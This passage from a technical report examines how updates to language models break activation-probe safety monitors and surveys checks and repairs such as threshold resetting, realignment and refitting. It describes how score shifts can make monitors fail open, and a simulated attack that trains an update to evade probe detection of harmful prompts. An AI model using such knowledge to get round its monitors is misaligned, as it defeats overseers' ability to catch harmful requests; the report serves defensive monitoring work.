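*s*′ = *μ*₁ + (*s* − *μ*₀) *σ*₁/*σ*₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. In the earlier example, with a shift of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, a benign prompt that used to score 1.8 now scores 2.66 and raises an alarm. Every prompt that used to score above 1.52 does the same.

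They tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer, after recording their predictions of its accuracy. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of the combinations. This figure overstates how well the model predicts changes, because the rate hardly changed in most combinations. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was accurate in 77% of cases. A version that used only the shift was accurate in 41% of these, so the change in spread matters too.

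Developers can use the model to explain an update's effect afterward but not to forecast it, because the model predicts the false-positive rate on a set of benign prompts from those same prompts' new scores.

A smaller experiment shows that the choice of training data can affect the shift. Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B v0.1 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. With both datasets, the error was larger after 25 steps than after 100 or 400.

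The direction of the shift partly explains the difference. At layer 12, safety training moved the average benign activation by 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of an entry. This shift was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), but it was large enough to move benign prompts about 2.1 units toward the harmful side. Alpaca moved the average benign activation by 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, so its position along the probe's direction hardly changed.

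A nearly perpendicular shift can still make a threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training makes the probe score ordinary prompts as more harmful, but they trained only one adapter per dataset and did not test this explanation directly.

### Checks a developer can run

After an update, a developer can pass stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. A count of about ten in a thousand is noisy, so Shire and Kim also estimated the change from the mean and standard deviation of all the stored scores. For a threshold *T*, the estimated ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one is

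*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀)]

where Φ(*x*) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The check raises a warning if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. With a shift of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, *G* is 6.4.

The next table compares four checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. These come from the first group of updates, which mostly turned base models into chat models. A combination counts as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

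| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed almost all of the damage, even though it is the only check that needs labelled harmful prompts. The estimate and the direct count performed about equally well. Both misclassified some cases, partly because the stored prompts are only a sample of the benign prompts a service will receive.

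The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, not just differences near the threshold. It caught the most damage but also raised a warning for nearly half of the harmless updates. For example, raising normally distributed scores by 0.2 standard deviations increases a 1% false-positive rate to only 1.7%, but with 1,000 prompts the test would usually detect the shift.

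The estimated rate assumes that scores far above the mean follow a normal distribution. In another test, Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores up or down by various amounts. The estimate still flagged 95% of damaged cases but cleared only 57% of undamaged ones. Real updates could cause a similar loss of accuracy if they shift scores in ways the first 156 cases did not include.

Measuring the overall similarity between the old and new activations is a poor substitute for these checks. Shire and Kim used centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that reaches 1 when two sets of activations have the same arrangement. It was at least 0.993 at every layer between the Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

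Benign prompts also can't reveal a change that affects only harmful ones. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls an update and trains it to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs. In those three runs, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points, but neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false-positive rate raised a warning. A check on a separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three. However, they designed this check after seeing the attack's results and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

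### Why some updates did more damage than others

Eight of the nine cells in the first group failed, compared with three of the nine in the second group, which consisted mostly of updates to chat models. Turning a base model into a chat model may change it more than updating an existing chat model does. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 study cited by Shire and Kim, supports this explanation. It found that a 5% threshold moved less after updates to chat models than after updates to base models.

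But the input format could also explain Shire and Kim's results. In the first group, every model received plain text. In the second, chat models received prompts in their official chat format, and the probes averaged only over the user's message.

A probe can fail in the opposite direction when it reads a different token. For the second group, Shire and Kim also tested probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, again choosing the best layer. The next table gives the factor by which the false-positive rate changed.

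| Update | Average over the user's message | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.25 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.045 |

The same Llama update made one probe fail closed and the other fail open, so a developer can't label an update safe or harmful for monitors in general. In the first three rows, the update also changed the model's input text, through a new system message or a switch to chat format, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

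Some updates also changed the model's configuration. The Mistral update that failed open altered how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back each token can attend. It was also the only headline case of failing open, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

There is even less evidence on compressed models. Shire and Kim did not test quantization, and Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. Quantization hardly changed the AUROC of Duan's probes, but this doesn't rule out a shift in their scores. Varshney notes that some quantization methods add a constant offset to each entry, which could produce such a shift. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which the frozen probe raised fewer alarms at its old threshold after compression set two of every four weights to zero.

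## Repairing a monitor after an update, and what each repair restores

A developer whose monitor fails after an update can change the threshold, the activations the probe receives or the probe itself. The table lists these options roughly from least to most effort.

| Repair | What it changes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-setting the threshold | Only the threshold | Stored benign prompts |
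| Re-estimating standardization | The means and standard deviations the probe uses to rescale activations | Stored prompts with the same mix of harmful and benign as the probe's training set |
| Realignment | The activations, which a fitted map converts back to the old version's coordinates | Unlabelled prompts run through both versions |
| Relative representation | The probe's input, which becomes a list of angles to example prompts | Unlabelled example prompts, and a probe already trained on such angles |
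| Refitting | The probe and its threshold | Labelled prompts |

All of these repairs depend on reference prompts that no attacker can alter and on an update from a trusted source.

### Re-setting the threshold

To set a new threshold, the developer runs stored benign prompts through the new version, scores them with the old probe, and picks the score that only the top 1% reach. This takes one pass over perhaps 1,000 prompts. The developer must have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, because they may score differently on the new version.

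Shire and Kim tested several repairs on the nine combinations of update and prompt set in their first group. Most of these combinations involved an update that turned a base model into a chat model. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair divided by the 1% target, so 1 is ideal.

| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
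| New threshold from fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| New threshold from live traffic, 1% harmful before and after the update | 0.98–1.09 |
| New threshold from live traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12–0.31 |
| New standardization from the probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
| New standardization from live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.74–24.36 |

Setting a new threshold using benign prompts restored the false-positive rate in every case, but it didn't always restore detection. After the update from Mistral's base model to its chat model, the probe with the new threshold caught 35% of harmful Aegis prompts, down from 40% before the update. Keeping the old threshold would have caught 79% but flagged 15% of benign prompts.

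Setting a new threshold can't repair a probe that has become worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones. In Duan's repair experiments, the privacy probe's AUROC fell by about 0.14 from 0.855. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would have caught 20% of positive cases before the update and 6% afterward.

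Developers who have no benign reference set can use the live-traffic method. They measure the share of unlabelled traffic that the old threshold flagged, then set the new threshold to flag the same share. This works only if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.326 flagged 1% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones, or about 1.4% of traffic that was 1% harmful. If harmful prompts rise to 5% of traffic, the threshold has to rise to keep the flagged share at 1.4%. The monitor then flags only 0.3% of benign prompts and 22% of harmful ones, down from 37%.

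Benign reference prompts also need to resemble the benign prompts the service receives. *The Base Case*, an anonymous study cited by Shire and Kim, found that a new threshold missed its target when the benign prompts came from a different population than those used to validate the old threshold.

### Re-estimating the standardization

After an update, the developer can recalculate the probe's stored means and standard deviations from the new version's activations while keeping the probe's weights and threshold. This corrects shifts and changes of scale in individual activation entries, but not rotations.

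Correcting the means alone accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement across the seven updates that Shire and Kim tested on Aegis prompts. They also cite a study of compressed models in which the same correction restored most of the detection lost at the old threshold.

The mix of benign and harmful reference prompts matters because the original means lie halfway between the averages of the two classes. Suppose a probe reads one activation entry, which averages 0 for benign prompts and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. In a balanced training set, the entry has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts is then at an activation of 2.326, or 0.94 after standardization. If the developer recalculates the mean and standard deviation from benign prompts alone, they become 0 and 1, and the same threshold of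 0.94 flags 17% of benign prompts, even if the model hasn't changed.

This explains the large errors in the last row of the table. Standardizing on live traffic or on benign prompts alone was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cases.

### Realignment

Realignment converts the new version's activations into the old version's coordinates, so that the frozen probe can read them. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a matrix *A* to the pairs of activations. If *h*(*x*) is the old activation for prompt *x* and *h*′(*x*) is the new one, the fit minimizes the total of

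‖*A* *h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖²

over all the prompts. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries in *A*. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It can't undo stretching, so it may be too limited for some updates. In the continued-training experiment described earlier, undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the change.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training subset. Of these, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111 without any labels.

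| Monitor | Combinations repaired, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 |
| Refusal | 9 |

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. This rule is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. Repaired probes often did much better. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

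Two controls suggest that the maps captured a real relationship between the versions. Random rotations made the probes much worse, and so did maps fitted to shuffled pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts.

Realignment may be less reliable after larger updates. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 study cited by Shire and Kim, tested probes across the post-training stages of two language models. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but it sometimes performed worse than refitting or even worse than no repair.

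### Why realignment can restore the ranking but not the threshold

Shire and Kim judged realignment by the false-positive rate at the old threshold and got much worse results. They fitted the maps on stored benign prompts and counted how often the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First group, mostly base to chat | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
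| Second group, mostly chat models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tuned models | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The two studies are compatible because they repaired different kinds of damage and measured different things. Duan's probes had lost ranking accuracy, and realignment restored it. Before the repair, Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so realignment could improve their ranking very little. Their AUROCs remained acceptable afterward, by criteria based on Duan's.

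A realignment map can also rescale the scores without changing their order. If it multiplied every score by 0.85 in the normal-distribution example, the false-positive rate at the old threshold would fall from 1% to 0.3% and the true-positive rate from 37% to 23%.

Ridge regression could cause this kind of shrinkage because its penalty favors small outputs. The effect could be strong with 1,000 prompts and activations of about 4,000 entries, because the prompts leave many directions undetermined and the penalty sets the map to zero along them. But Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. In one comparison, Procrustes kept the false-positive rate closer to its target than ridge did in six of seven updates with a weakly regularized probe, but in only two of seven with a more strongly regularized one.

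A developer can combine the repairs by realigning the activations and then re-setting the threshold on the realigned scores. The benign prompts used to set the new threshold should be different from those used to fit the realignment map. A map with millions of parameters can reproduce the old activations much better for the prompts it was fitted on than for new ones, so a threshold based on the fitting prompts could be wrong for other prompts.

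### Describing activations by their similarity to examples

A relative representation replaces an activation's coordinates with its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. With *k* anchors *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, a prompt *x* becomes the list

*r*(*x*) = (angle between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*a*₁), …, angle between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*a*ₖ))

The developer trains the probe on these lists of angles from the start. When the model changes, the developer runs the anchors through the new version and applies the old probe to the new angles. The list always has *k* entries, so this works even if the two models have activations of different sizes.

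Suppose a prompt's activation is (0, 2) and two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1). The prompt's angles to the anchors are 90° and 45°. If an update rotates every activation by 30° and doubles it, the prompt moves to (−2, 3.46) but the angles stay the same. An ordinary probe would receive very different numbers. If the update instead adds (1, 0) to every activation, the angles become 63° and 37°, so a relative representation doesn't protect against every shift.

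Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles. This avoids having to match layers between models, but it also gives layers with longer activations more influence on the angles.

The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on one model and applied unchanged to others, using 300 or 600 anchors. The last column is for the probe that had transferred best among the other models, chosen without using labels from the target.

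| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exchanges, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe exchanges, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The right answer to a two-choice TruthfulQA question | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

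Using angles reduced accuracy only slightly on the same model, and moving to another model reduced it more. Even so, ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of entries.

Transfer sometimes failed completely. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe for correct mathematics solutions had an AUROC of about 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. The transferred TruthfulQA probes were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model performed well. In both cases the model's activations contained the information, but not in the arrangement the transferred probe had learned. A developer would need labelled examples from the new model to detect the failure.

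Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA. Anchored probes that used all layers lost less AUROC than ordinary probes or single-layer anchored probes. Shire and Kim report that the ordinary probes in this experiment lost 0.051 to 0.097 under LoRA. In Duan's repair experiments, probes trained on XSTest lost a median of at most 0.010, so the benefit of anchoring may depend heavily on the fine-tuning.

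These AUROCs don't show whether an old threshold would still work. When Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false-positive rate instead, the losses from moving a monitor between models were larger.

### Refitting with labels

Refitting recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC in Duan's tests, but it adds little when the update leaves the monitor's ranking intact. Shire and Kim found that refitting after updates from base to chat models raised AUROC by a median of only 0.006, even though many of the old thresholds no longer worked.

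The work needed to repair a probe depends on what it detects. If it detects harmful requests, the old labels still apply, because the requests don't change with the model. If it detects something about the model's own replies, such as deception, the updated model may behave differently on the same prompts, so someone has to label its replies again.

To give an idea of the scale, Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 training prompts to build probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and detect requests for cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts. They recommend storing activations on disk to speed up this search. After an update, the stored activations come from the old version of the model, so the developer has to generate new ones to refit the probe. The old activations could still supply half of each pair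 for realignment.

Using very long prompts made probe training 22 times as expensive for Kramár and colleagues. They got similar accuracy from probes that trained only on short prompts but combined the scores of individual tokens differently.

A refitted probe needs the same validation as a new one, because it can learn a different property than the old probe did, as happened in Jayabahu's experiment.

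### Predicting which monitors will fail

Before running the updated model, Duan also tried to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose. The predictor used the type of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between class centers.

To test it on unfamiliar cases, Duan left out one group at a time during training. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The baseline is the best of several simple lookups, which use the average loss of similar cases as their prediction.

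| Group left out of training | Best lookup | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One language model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One type of update | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The predictor can help a developer with many monitors decide which to check first. In Duan's tests, checking only the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. Most of the predictor's accuracy came from basic facts about the update and the monitor. Adding all the other measurements raised the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.70 in ordinary cross-validation.

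The predictor can't replace measurement, and Duan describes its role as "triage, not certification." A rank correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation in the ranks unexplained, so some probes with a low predicted risk will fail. The data also include only two language models, which limits what the predictor could learn about a third.

The predictor estimates changes in AUROC, not in error rates at the old threshold, so even a perfect forecast of AUROC would have missed all 11 threshold failures that Shire and Kim found.

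### What developers have published

Kramár and colleagues helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but their paper doesn't cover refitting or rechecking the probes when Gemini changes. It focuses on changes in the input. For example, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the design they selected missed 3%.

One monitoring system clears a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and sends cases in between to a language model. In one version, the language model reviewed about 8% of requests. A model update that raised every score could cause the system to block more harmless requests without this review, while one that lowered every score could let more attacks through unreviewed.

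Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a general commitment that its classifiers "will be regularly updated," according to ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. A developer could meet such a commitment by training its classifiers on newly discovered attacks, without measuring a probe's error rates at each model release.

Anthropic also uses a probe to screen traffic. But an outsider who knows that a release includes a probe still can't tell whether the company refitted it, re-set its threshold, or kept both from an earlier model. A developer could settle this by publishing the date of the last refit and the error rates on the same prompts before and after each update.

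Computer security has a precedent in a 2026 paper by Berlin, cited by Shire and Kim, on detectors that companies retrain regularly. At each release, Berlin's method recalibrates the scores on benign examples over the whole range of false-positive rates, so that a customer's existing threshold keeps its intended rate.
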